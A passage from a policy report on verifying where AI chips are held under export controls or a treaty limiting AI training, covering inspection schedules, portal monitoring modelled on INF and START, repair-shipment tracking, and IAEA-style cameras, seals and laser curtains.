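| 7 days | 2% | 21% | 63% | 120 |

An annual visit is therefore close to useless against a temporary absence, and even weekly visits miss more than a third of week-long ones.

The real workload is higher because the inspectors check only a sample. Suppose 1% of the chips at a site of 10,000 are missing for 30 days and the inspectors check 230 chips per visit. Each visit during that time has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, so the inspectors need 31 visits a year instead of 28. That comes to about 7,200 checks a year, nearly three-quarters of the number of chips on site.

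### Chips that never come back

When a host removes chips permanently, every later visit is another chance to notice, so the delay matters most. With one visit a year on a known date, a host that removes chips just afterwards has a full year before the next visit. Random visits averaging one a year can leave an even longer gap, since the mean wait is a year and there is a 10% chance that it exceeds 2.3 years. With 12 random visits a year on average, the mean wait is a month, with a 10% chance of more than 70 days. A sensible schedule might combine an annual count on a fixed date, which limits the delay, with random visits, which stop the host from relying on a full year without inspection.

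Checking only a small sample of chips at each visit delays detection. If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors check 45 per visit, each visit has only a 36% chance of detecting that any are missing, so detection takes nearly three visits on average.

The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes small amounts that add up. For chips, a protracted diversion might involve removing 20 "faulty" units a week from a site of 10,000. After five weeks 1% of the chips would be gone, and after a year about 10%, at which point checking 22 chips at random would probably reveal the theft. Infrequent inspections detect this kind of theft fairly well, as long as the inspectors know how many chips should be there. They are worst at detecting a large number of chips that leave together and come back soon.

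### Showing the same chips twice

A host can also replace missing chips with chips from another site. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, lists a similar method among its examples of concealment, in which a state borrows nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection.

For example, a host might declare two sites of 5,000 chips each but have secretly removed 1,000 from the first. When inspectors announce a visit to the first site, the host could bring over 1,000 chips from the second, then return them before the inspectors visit the second site later that week. The inspectors would count 5,000 chips at each site.

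Checking serial numbers should reveal chips borrowed from another site, since they are on that site's list. Attestation would reveal them even if the host had switched the labels. But a verifier that doesn't trust the attestation keys would have to rely on timed calculations, which a borrowed chip would pass as easily as the original.

Inspecting both sites at once would solve the problem, but it requires more inspectors. The alternative is to restrict movement. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits of rooms and buildings during a visit, so that the host can't move chips unnoticed. Baker also suggests a minimum holding period, during which a site may not ship out chips it has just received. Otherwise, a host that can't produce a chip could always claim to have just shipped it out.

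*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require 14 days' notice of any transfer. An unannounced shipment of chips would then be a violation in itself, but someone would still have to detect it.

### How quickly missing chips can do harm

Under an agreement that limits training, the harm comes from what the missing chips compute. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full use, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 12 days.

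In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Scher and colleagues call 50% utilization "realistic but optimistic". At half of Shavit's rate, 1,000 chips take 23 days, and at 40% of it they take 29. But an operator can recover the lost time by using less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100. Scher and colleagues' own example assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which brings the speed back to almost exactly Shavit's figure. Twelve days is therefore a fair estimate for a skilled operator, and three to four weeks for a less skilled one. Moving and installing the chips takes extra time.

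A host can shorten the run by taking more chips. The next table assumes a site of 100,000 H100s, with 12 random visits a year and 230 checks per visit. It also assumes that the run reaches 10²⁴ operations at half of Shavit's rate and that the host returns the chips as soon as the run ends.

| Chips taken | Length of the run | Chance that inspectors find a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 231 days | 79% |
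| 1,000 | 23 days | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7% |

Shavit found that using more chips makes detection more likely when the chips keep a log, but when inspectors can only count chips, the host is less likely to be caught if it takes many and finishes before the next inspection. The last row understates the chance of detection, because 10,000 chips fill about ten trucks and would take much longer to move and reconnect than to use. If that added two weeks to the absence, the inspectors' chance of catching it would rise to about 40%. To have a 90% chance of catching the 1,000-chip run, they would have to visit about 40 times a year, or every nine days.

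These figures depend heavily on the limit. If an agreement allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ operations, a host with 10,000 diverted H100s would need 231 days at half of Shavit's rate to reach it. With four random visits a year, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one fell during the run, and almost any reasonable sample would reveal a gap of that size. So the case for continuous monitoring is strong under MIRI's proposed limit but much weaker under one a hundred times higher.

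But the higher limit might not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 231 days this year would take 77 days next year and 26 the year after on the same chips. An agreement that began with quarterly visits might need near-continuous monitoring within two or three years, unless it also slowed research into better training methods, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

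### The IAEA's timetable

The IAEA faced the same question about how late is too late. Its answer was to start from *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 glossary states that the time to detection should roughly match it, and sets goals for three categories of material:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting an abrupt diversion |
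|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

The 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times, but instead of repeating the fixed goals, its section on safeguards methods describes performance targets that the agency sets for each state.

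An AI chip most resembles the metal, because it is ready to use as soon as it has power, cooling and a network. Applying the IAEA's reasoning to the MIRI limit would give a detection goal of a few weeks for 1,000 chips, about the same as the strictest nuclear goal of one month. That nuclear goal was a compromise, since converting metal takes only 7 to 10 days.

The IAEA accepts longer delays in states where it has concluded that there are no secret nuclear activities, because diverted material is less dangerous without a hidden plant to process it. A verifier of AI chips could likewise relax its timetable if it were confident that a country had no hidden data centers. Their absence would be hard to establish, since an ordinary warehouse with a large power supply might serve as one.

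### When late detection is good enough

For export controls, a delay of several months in detecting diversion may be acceptable, because late punishment still hurts. A truckload of 1,000 chips gains about $25 million in value on its way to China. If BIS eventually catches half of the companies that divert such a load, a penalty above $50 million makes diversion unprofitable on average, whether the penalty comes after two months or two years. A large cloud company would also fear losing its supply of new chips, which could cost it far more.

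The calculation works only for a company that still exists when the penalty arrives. A front company can sell the chips, empty its bank account and close. People can disappear too, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of the men charged in the Super Micro case, is still at large. A late penalty also doesn't bring the chips back, and their new owner may use them for years. Still, each month of delay adds only a little to the damage, since a month of Chinese access to 1,000 more chips is unlikely to be decisive.

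An agreement to prevent a dangerous training run is different because the damage may be complete when the run ends. The finished model is a file, and Shavit points out that its owner can copy it without anyone noticing, so seizing the chips afterwards would not undo the violation. To prevent the violation, the verifier has to notice the missing chips, convince the other governments and get them to act before the run is over. If inspectors take a month to discover that chips are missing, a 23-day run will already have finished.

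Slow detection also weakens an agreement before anyone breaks it. Baker argues that when verification is poor, each state is less afraid of getting caught and has more reason to cheat in case the other side already is.

The history of nuclear arms control provides some evidence that late detection can be good enough. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of medium-range missiles. According to Baker, the United States first accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began work on a banned missile, and Russia still needed about two more years to finish testing it. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The delay did limited harm because missile programs are slow, but a three-week training run would be over long before detection that late.

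Baker also found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. This suggests that periodic inspections deter diversion, though it may be partly because states preferred to build secret facilities. Iraq came close to doing so. After the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, it planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, and gave up only because bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed. Inspections that would detect a diversion only afterward may not deter a government in a hurry.

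A single run just over the limit is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations as the limit because they expect models of that size to be harmless with current methods, and they wanted a margin for error. If they are right, a verifier that discovers one such run a month late still has time to respond before the violator trains something dangerous. This argument fails if the violator has enough chips to start with a much larger run.

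The MIRI draft calls for continuous on-site verification at every declared facility rather than periodic visits. The main purpose is to check what the chips are doing, but inspectors or cameras that are always present could also detect chips leaving. Governments would also update their chip registers every 90 days, which is far too slow to catch a 23-day run.

### Cheaper ways to check more often

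Before accepting permanent equipment, a host might reasonably ask whether more frequent checks would be enough. Unannounced visits are the obvious option, but their value depends on how much warning the host actually gets. According to Baker, the IAEA traditionally gave 24 hours' notice of inspections. States that accept its stronger Additional Protocols agree to admit inspectors within two hours.

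The amount of notice before an inspection could be decisive for chips, because a thousand H100s fit into one truck. If they were in a building 20 kilometers away, several crews might get them back into their racks within a day, but would be unlikely to do so within two hours. Travel can also alert the host that inspectors are coming. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours from an international airport, which would give a host that watches arrivals up to half a day to prepare. Inspectors who live in the country would avoid this problem.

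Frequent visits also disrupt the site. For a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, since chips work in groups. On that assumption, visiting a site of 100,000 chips 40 times a year and checking 230 chips each time would use up about 2.5% of its annual computing capacity.

Random return requests avoid inspection visits by giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office. BIS could lend the owner replacements from a reserve while the chips are away. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

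Each request works like an inspection visit that checks one chip. If 1% of the chips at a site have been permanently removed, 230 requests spread over a year have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them. If the chips are away for only 30 days, it takes about 2,800 requests a year to have the same chance. At a site with 10,000 chips, that means asking for more than a quarter of them.

At a site with 1% of its chips missing, only two or three of the 230 requests would be for missing chips, few enough for a smuggler to fly those chips back before the deadline. If half the chips were missing, about 115 requests would be for missing chips. The method would do little for an agreement between rivals, because the owner could fetch a chip from a secret site in the same country in an afternoon.

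Shavit proposes a variant in which the host sends chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing storage devices that hold sensitive data. This may appeal to a host that doesn't want foreigners in its data center, but the deadline for sending chips would have to be much shorter for the inspection to show which building a chip came from.

Video walkthroughs are probably the cheapest way to check often. Avellar and Grunewald recommend them for sites that can't install fixed cameras, and as a follow-up when another check raises suspicion. They want the video to include cryptographically signed times and locations, so a forger would have to fake the time and location live, as well as the picture.

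The proposed video walkthroughs take place on a scheduled day, which gives up the main advantage of a video call. Since nobody has to travel, an auditor could call at any time with an hour's notice, as long as the operator kept someone on duty to answer. Time would limit how many chips the auditor could check. At two minutes per chip, 45 chips would take an hour and a half, and 230 would take nearly eight hours.

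Suppose a verifier made 12 surprise video calls a year with 45 checks each, and the host used no replicas. If 1% of the chips left for good, the verifier would discover it after 84 days on average. That would be a large improvement for export controls. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department's inspection came seven months after the largest known shipments. But if the chips came back after 23 days, the verifier would have only a 24% chance of catching their removal.

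More visits or calls would be an inefficient way to close that gap, because most would fall on days when nothing is missing. The diversions that visitors are most likely to miss are also the bulkiest, and anyone posted at the gate would have trouble overlooking ten trucks full of servers.

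## Controlling what enters and leaves the site

In *perimeter and portal monitoring*, the host closes the site's boundary except for a few exits, called *portals*. The verifier keeps someone at the portals permanently to check everything that passes through. Chips that leave for three weeks and come back are therefore checked twice.

Suppose a repair firm is coming on Tuesday to collect 16 faulty chips. On Monday the host declares the shipment, with serial numbers and destination. At the loading dock, the verifier's staff check the numbers, open or X-ray some of the boxes, and search the rest of the truck for anything that could hold another chip. Both sides sign a record and keep a copy. If the staff find a seventeenth chip, they hold the truck until the host explains it.

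Equipment entering the site needs similar checks, because the verifier has to add new chips to the list of those that should be there, and a host that wants to empty some racks unnoticed may need to bring in replicas to fill them.

A portal records only the chips that enter and leave, so inspectors still have to count the chips on site at the start. If they count 10,000 on the first day, and the record then shows 300 leaving and 200 arriving, the site should hold 9,900. Any error in the first count stays in the total until inspectors count again.

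### What data centers already have

A large data center typically has a fence with a guarded vehicle gate, doors that open only with an employee's badge, and a loading dock where staff unpack and log new equipment. Servers usually carry an *asset tag*, a barcode or radio label that links each server to its entry in the operator's database. Many operators also shred old storage drives on site so that customers' data can't leave the building.

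Even the security rules for BIS's Validated End Users leave the operator in charge of these measures. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator would have to add something to each:

| Existing measure | Problem for the verifier | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and walls | The host can make a new opening | Patrols and checks against the building plans |
| Guards | They work for the host | The verifier's own staff at the portals |
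| Badge records | The host issues the badges and can edit the log | A separate record of people and vehicles |
| Loading dock and cameras | The host can use another door or alter the recording | Closing other large doors, and sending recordings straight to the verifier |
| Asset tags | The host prints them | The manufacturer's serial numbers, backed by attestation |

Scher and Thiergart judge that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. They rate the feasibility of perimeter and portal monitoring as "High" and estimate that designing it and putting it in place would take less than two years. A "High" rating means they know of no major technological hurdle, though some details may be finicky. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low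 confidence in most of their ratings.

The rating is plausible as a judgment of the technology, since things like fences already exist. It gives less assurance that the system would withstand a determined host. The same report considers governments that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and ordinary data center security has never had to stop the building's owner.

Existing security also tends to focus on who enters, while a verifier cares more about what leaves. A guard who checks every visitor's badge may let a pallet of scrap leave for the recycler without inspecting it. "Jointly monitored" could mean that the host supplies a video feed, that foreign staff stand at the dock with their own scanner, or anything in between. A video feed would add little if the host could edit it.

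### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The main precedent comes from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar SS-25. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk and was still assembling the SS-25 there. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the official American history's chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages also differed in length by 20 centimeters, but the canisters hid the difference.

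American negotiators in particular insisted on a permanent presence, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The INF Treaty let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but could not enter the plant. A data center operator might find similar terms easier to accept than regular inspections, because the verifier's staff would not need to go near the running servers after the initial count.

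The Americans began work at Votkinsk in July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the same history, describes a 4.7-kilometer perimeter and a compound 50 yards from the plant's main exit, beside the road and railway. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, who worked in pairs. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each country kept an original of the monthly report.

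Keeping four people on duty at all times takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week. The American team also needed interpreters, technicians, medical staff and cooks. A contractor supplied up to 23 of the team's 30 members. Even the nurse took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic.

The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that neither country had put an arms factory under 24-hour inspection before. Hercules built a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, and the United States added a special exit road for large vehicles. Each week 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left. The inspectors watched every departure but measured only cargo that might be as large as a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 meters long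 and 1.02 meters across. At first they used a tape measure and a measuring rod.

The Americans needed more than a tape measure at Votkinsk, because permitted missiles were leaving in canisters that could have held banned ones. The treaty let them have a canister of their choice opened up to eight times a year, and X-ray railcars with a large machine called CargoScan.

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. In early 1990 the Americans considered it ready, but Soviet officials still had objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the data tapes. On March 1 a railcar came out carrying a missile, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to leave the car in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. On March 9 the Soviets removed it and two more missiles without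 a scan. The Americans took photographs and had the first missile's canister opened, and the Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. After five days of talks at the plant, the two sides agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) calls this "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point in the treaty's history.

The inspectors could ask for the railcar to stay but could not keep it there. Staff at a data center portal would be in the same position, since the host controls the gate and the police outside it. They could stop a truck from leaving only with the host's cooperation, but they could report within minutes that it had left unchecked. If a training run takes three weeks, that warning might give other governments time to respond.

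The dispute is also a reason for caution about MIRI's two-year estimate. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987. Inspectors were watching the gates seven months later, and the cameras and traffic barriers were working after about 18 months. The X-ray machine took 27 months. Monitoring at a data center could probably start with inspectors and hand searches while the two sides argued over scanners, if they had already agreed that a search could replace a scan.

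Portal monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Monitors had also begun work under START, a treaty on long-range weapons, at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine in January 1995. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, if the host had not declared that a vehicle was carrying a monitored item, the host's escort had to demonstrate to the monitors' satisfaction that it contained none. A similar rule would require a data center operator to show that a dumpster full of packaging held no chips.

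The treaty also let the inspecting side install its own equipment instead of depending on the host's. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment each country could bring, including television cameras, and allows it to store spare parts on site. Using existing cameras, as MIRI suggests, would be cheaper but would make inspectors less independent of the host.

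Baker found no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and START. That is encouraging, but there were few known attempts at serious violations, so the systems faced few real tests. The inspectors at Votkinsk may have deterred the Soviet Union from shipping banned missiles, or it may never have intended to ship them. The INF portals also covered only one plant in each country.

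### A missile stage and a chip

Inspectors at Magna could ignore most of the traffic, including employees going home, because a rocket stage over three meters long doesn't fit in a car. But one person can carry a tray with four AI chips, and a single H100 module would fit in a backpack. At a data center, a chip could also fit in a toolbox, a cleaning cart, a trash bag or the casing of an ordinary server.

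The verifier therefore has to decide how small a leak to worry about. If it searches vehicles but not people, a host could still use its employees as couriers. If twenty employees each carried out one chip per working day, they would move 1,000 chips in 50 working days. This is slower than using a truck, and any of the twenty could reveal the scheme. But it is still fast enough to matter under a limit as strict as MIRI's, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a few weeks.

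Searching people would close much of this gap. Airports do it routinely, and a chip module with its metal heat sink should be easy to see on an X-ray of a bag. Employees may resent the searches, but diamond mines and mints have similar rules, and most people working in a data center have no reason to take computer parts home.

Violations were also easier to identify at a missile portal. No SS-20 could lawfully leave Votkinsk, so even one departure would have been a violation. But AI chips routinely leave data centers lawfully, so portal staff have to distinguish permitted departures from diversions that look the same.

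### Nine chips a week

Chips leave the site most regularly for repair. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 450 a year, or roughly nine a week. A host could try to hide working chips among the faulty ones.

If failures are random and independent, the number of failures will vary from week to week but exceed 16 only about once every two and a half years. A verifier could therefore investigate any week in which more than 16 chips leave the site, and would rarely investigate an honest host. But a host that knew the threshold could add working chips to each week's failures until the total reached 16, removing about 380 working chips a year.

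Comparing the yearly total with the expected 450 would let a host hide far fewer chips. The total would exceed 500 by chance only about one year in a hundred, so a host that wanted to stay below that figure could hide about 50 extra chips.

That works only if the verifier knows the true failure rate, which is doubtful. The study behind the 0.45% figure covered only 1,056 chips, which implies about five replacements a year, too few for a precise estimate. Conditions at the supercomputer in the study also differ from those at a site that trains large models day and night. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supercomputer's A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, were busy about half the time and its H100s only about 20%. The supercomputer's engineers found that one common type of error often occurred during demanding AI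 tests. A host could therefore plausibly claim that its chips fail more often. If it claimed a rate of 1.45% and the verifier had no evidence against it, the host could remove 1,000 working chips a year.

Repair practices can increase the number of chips leaving the site. If technicians send out a whole four-chip tray whenever one of its chips fails, 450 failures a year would mean removing 1,800 chips from the building, about 1,350 of which would still work.

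For export controls, a leak of 380 chips a year is a fairly small problem. At the prices given earlier, the seller would earn about $9.5 million, while the site's 100,000 chips cost about $2.5 billion. Few operators would risk their supply of new chips for that amount, though it might tempt a dishonest repair manager. Under an agreement with MIRI's training limit, however, a host that had collected those 380 chips could use them to reach the limit in about two months.

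### Following each chip to the repair shop

Tracking serial numbers leaves far less opportunity for diversion than tracking totals. The portal staff record the serial number of each chip that leaves, and the repair center confirms when it arrives. If delivery takes two weeks, only about 17 chips would be in transit at any time, and the verifier could ask about any that didn't arrive. Replacements go through the same process in reverse. The host's claimed failure rate then matters much less, because the verifier can account for each chip even if thousands leave the site.

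The record is reliable only if the repair center's confirmation is accurate. Under an agreement between rival governments, a chip maker in the host's own country might falsely confirm that chips arrived. A smuggler could also intercept a working chip in transit and send on a broken one with the same label. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this kind of swap in their proposal for random return requests. Attestation may not expose it, since a truly broken chip can't sign anything.

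The verifier could test chips before they leave, but it is hard to tell whether a chip is faulty. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors on 848 older chips over about two and a half years, although a few chips produced more than half of them. Technicians can clear many of these errors with a reset or a reboot, so a logged error is a poor reason to let a chip leave. A short test may also miss an intermittent fault that justifies replacing the chip.

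Random testing can still reveal a pattern of working chips leaving the site. Suppose a host doubled its outgoing flow from 450 to 900 chips a year by adding 450 that worked. If the portal staff tested eight of the 900 at random, they would find at least one working chip more than 99% of the time, and four on average. A single working chip might have an intermittent fault, but four out of eight would be hard to explain.

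The simplest approach might be to keep failed chips from leaving the site. Technicians could crush them in front of the verifier's staff, much as they already shred storage drives. The manufacturer would then have to honor the warranty without getting the chips back. It may resist this because it learns from examining failures and can reuse some components. At $25,000 a chip, a year's replacements would cost about $11 million, so someone would have to decide who pays.

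Old chips replaced in a fleet upgrade can't just be crushed, because they still have resale value. If the host replaced all 100,000 chips over six months, about 3,800 would leave each week, compared with nine during ordinary repairs. Losing track of 1% of them would mean 1,000 missing chips, more than ordinary repairs would remove in two years. However, operators plan upgrades months ahead, and 100,000 H100s would fill only about a hundred trucks. The verifier could bring in extra staff for those months and count each load at the dock and again at the destination.

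### Gaps in the boundary

Construction is probably the hardest ordinary activity to monitor. Data centers often expand while they are running, which brings in hundreds of temporary workers and many trucks carrying tools and debris. A contractor may also need to take down part of the fence. One solution is to treat the new building as a separate site, with a solid barrier between it and the working halls. The operator would install no chips there until the building had its own working portals, and staff would check the barrier daily.

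Shared buildings cause a different problem. Many data centers rent space to dozens of companies, whose technicians come and go with their own equipment. Some of these tenants may have no AI chips and may object to a foreign inspector searching their bags. The verifier could move the portal from the street gate to the door of the hall that holds the AI chips. That leaves fewer people to search but more walls, ceilings and cable ducts to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centers, where their present owners could still own and use them. This would avoid the problem, but at considerable expense.

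Emergency exits have to open from the inside, so the host can't lock them. It can fit them with alarms and omit the outside handles, and the verifier can require an explanation for every opening. Fire alarms are harder to deal with, because everyone leaves at once through every door and nobody will stop to search bags. The verifier could check a random sample of chips after each evacuation, and investigate any site where fire alarms go off far more often than at others.

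The people at the portal are also a weak point. A host has years to get to know them and may try to bribe or threaten them. Staff at Votkinsk worked in pairs, which made this harder because a bribe would have had to reach two people. The American commanders there also initially rotated every three or four weeks. A verifier could rotate its staff between sites at short notice, so that the host doesn't know who will be on duty. It could also test them by sending undeclared dummy chips through the portal in toolboxes and scrap. If the staff caught all 20 dummies, the verifier could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in seven.

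## Cameras and seals inside the data center

If a chip gets past the staff at a portal, nobody may notice until the next count. Cameras and seals inside the building can show that nobody has opened a rack since inspectors last checked it, so the inspectors don't need to recheck its chips. Such an unbroken record gives a verifier *continuity of knowledge*.

Such a record could save inspectors a lot of work. Without it, at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors who check 230 chips at each random visit would need about 31 visits a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 30-day absence of 1% of the chips. With it, they could concentrate on new arrivals and on racks that someone has opened. Under the IAEA verification agreement discussed in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), seals and cameras similarly let inspectors concentrate their measurements at a few key points.

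Losing the monitoring record matters less for chips than for some nuclear material. *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2021) describes German stores that will hold more than 1,000 casks of spent reactor fuel for decades. Fuel in a closed cask is very hard to verify again, so the IAEA requires two separate systems to preserve the record. Chips are much easier to recheck. If a camera watching 20 racks of 72 chips each fails, inspectors can test a sample of those 1,440 chips without rechecking the rest of the site.

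### Where the cameras would go

The IAEA installs cameras in storage areas, around the pools where spent fuel cools, and at every transit point for nuclear material (Fournier, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, 2016). Some have fisheye lenses. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* gives their field of view as 180 degrees, so one camera could replace four.

Fisheye lenses suit a big open hall better than a long, narrow aisle, where the farthest racks would take up only a small part of the picture. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the host's. They want the cameras focused on the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. If an agreement limits the connections between chips, the cameras might also show someone changing the cables.

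No single position covers everything:

| Camera position | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| End of the aisle, facing the rack fronts | Doors opening and trays sliding out | Work behind a technician's back or an open door |
| Behind the racks | Changes to cables, power and cooling | Trays leaving from the front |
| Doors of the hall | People and carts going in and out | Chips in bags or toolboxes |
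| Repair bench and spare-parts store | Technicians opening trays and handling spares | Which chip is which |

A site with 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks would have about 1,400 racks. If each camera covered 20 racks, the site would need 140 cameras, 70 for the fronts and 70 for the backs. It would need 280 if the front and back of every rack each had to appear in two overlapping views. The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide in 2023, so a single large data center might need a fifth as many.

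### How often to take a picture

The IAEA's cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Gabor Hadfi, then head of the agency's surveillance team, told Fournier that stills save battery power and are easier to process and analyze than film. Cameras in storage areas can use long intervals because moving the material takes a crane, which would probably still be in view in the next picture.

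A server tray weighs 29 kilograms, so two technicians can lift it by hand. Suppose they can pull one out and slide a replica into its place in 90 seconds. If a camera takes a picture every ten minutes on average, at times they can't predict, each swap has a 15% chance of being photographed. Taking 1,000 chips, at four per tray, would require 250 swaps, and the camera would photograph about 37 of them. But technicians who know when the camera takes its pictures could fit every swap between two pictures.

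The interval between pictures therefore has to be shorter than the fastest possible swap. At one picture every 30 seconds, a 90-second swap would appear in three pictures, enough to show one tray coming out and another going in. The 90 seconds is an assumption, and a verifier would need to time a practiced crew on the actual racks. The camera at the door of the hall would need to take a picture every second or respond to movement, because someone with a cart may pass in a few seconds.

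### Signing, storing and sending the pictures

A picture is useful to the verifier only if the host can't alter it. The IAEA's *Next Generation Surveillance System* puts each camera in a housing that reveals tampering. A protected core inside holds the optical sensor and the secret keys, and three layers of cryptography secure the pictures. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that the agency had almost finished replacing its older cameras with these.

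The camera signs a short fingerprint of each picture with its secret key, much as a chip signs a random number in attestation. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. If the camera also signs the time and a running number, the host can't pass off an old picture as a new one or delete a picture without leaving a gap in the sequence.

The pictures would be easy to store and transmit. If 280 cameras each took one every 30 seconds, they would produce about 800,000 a day. At half a megabyte each, the pictures would take up 400 gigabytes a day, or 36 terabytes over three months, which fits on a few hard drives. Sending them out as they are taken would need a connection of about 37 megabits a second, which is trivial for a data center.

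Whether the cameras need to send pictures immediately depends on how soon the verifier has to act. At some nuclear plants, inspectors review the pictures on site at their next visit. That could be good enough for export controls, but under a strict training limit, 1,000 diverted chips might finish a banned run in 23 days. The IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities in 2023, and staff at its headquarters review what the equipment sends, according to the IAEA's brochure on safeguards. Remote transmission also reveals failing equipment early. A host that doesn't want pictures to leave the building might accept a sealed computer that analyzes them on site and sends out only alarms, though the host and verifier would still have to negotiate what the cameras may film.

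### Seals on the racks

Cameras show who is working on a rack, and adding a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA's best-known seal is a single-use metal cap with unique markings inside. Inspectors remove it and take it to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with their records. Another seal, the COBRA, uses a cable of many optical fibers. Closing it cuts some fibers at random, which creates a pattern of light. Inspectors can check the seal on site by photographing this pattern and comparing it with the original.

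Requiring an inspector every time a sealed rack is opened would be a nuisance in a data center. Suppose that for every failed chip it replaces, the operator of the 100,000-chip site opens ten racks for other maintenance. With about 450 chip replacements a year, inspectors would have to attend nearly 5,000 openings, or 13 to 14 a day.

Electronic seals are a better fit. The type Fournier describes sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber and records in encrypted memory when the loop is opened and for how long. Operators may open and close the seal themselves, and inspectors later compare the record with the work the operator declared. The IAEA has begun replacing that model with a newer one, which it says it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. It finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

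In a data center, the fiber loop could run through the front and back doors of each rack. If a cooling pipe leaks onto a rack worth over $2 million, a technician can open the door immediately, without waiting for an inspector. The seal records the opening and triggers the nearest camera to take pictures every second. The operator then reports which tray came out, and the verifier checks the report against the pictures and, if the tray leaves the site, the portal record.

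Sealing every tray as well would take 25,000 seals at this site, almost as many as the 26,000 the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Sealing might still be worthwhile for spare trays, which sit on shelves outside the locked racks. Scher and Thiergart also discuss tamper-evident seals or packaging on the chips themselves, which they expect to take one to five years to develop. They note that a seal can reveal tampering but doesn't prevent it.

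Neither a camera nor a seal can show whether a chip is a working one or a replica. A replica can have the right casing, labels and blinking lights, and the chips are hidden under their heat sinks. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, which sets out IAEA funding priorities, lists non-optical surveillance among the possible features of future cameras. A thermal camera in a server hall could show that a server is warm, but a replica with a heater inside would also be warm.

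The verifier first tests each chip in its rack. If the chip passes attestation and the record shows that nobody has opened the rack since, it is still the same chip. After a repair, the verifier would need to retest every tray that came out before accepting the rack as sealed again. Otherwise, a technician could take a tray to the bench, replace its working chips with broken ones and return it in full view of the cameras.

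### The laser curtain

A laser curtain raises an alarm when something crosses a virtual boundary around the items. Its scanners send out pulses of laser light and calculate the distance to an object from the time each pulse takes to return. Sequeira and colleagues describe a version in which each scanner makes 5 to 20 sweeps a second, has a range of up to 200 meters and is accurate to 3 centimeters. A computer on site combines the data from several scanners into a three-dimensional map.

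The inspector divides the map into zones, which can be as small as the space for a single cask. When an object above a set size enters a zone, the system records the time, the zone and the laser data, and can trigger ordinary cameras. The inspector can use the sequence of alarms to confirm, for example, that a cask went from the truck to its declared place. In a mock-up, four scanners monitored 48 zones. The scanners supply their own light, so they work in a dark hall, where an ordinary camera would record little.

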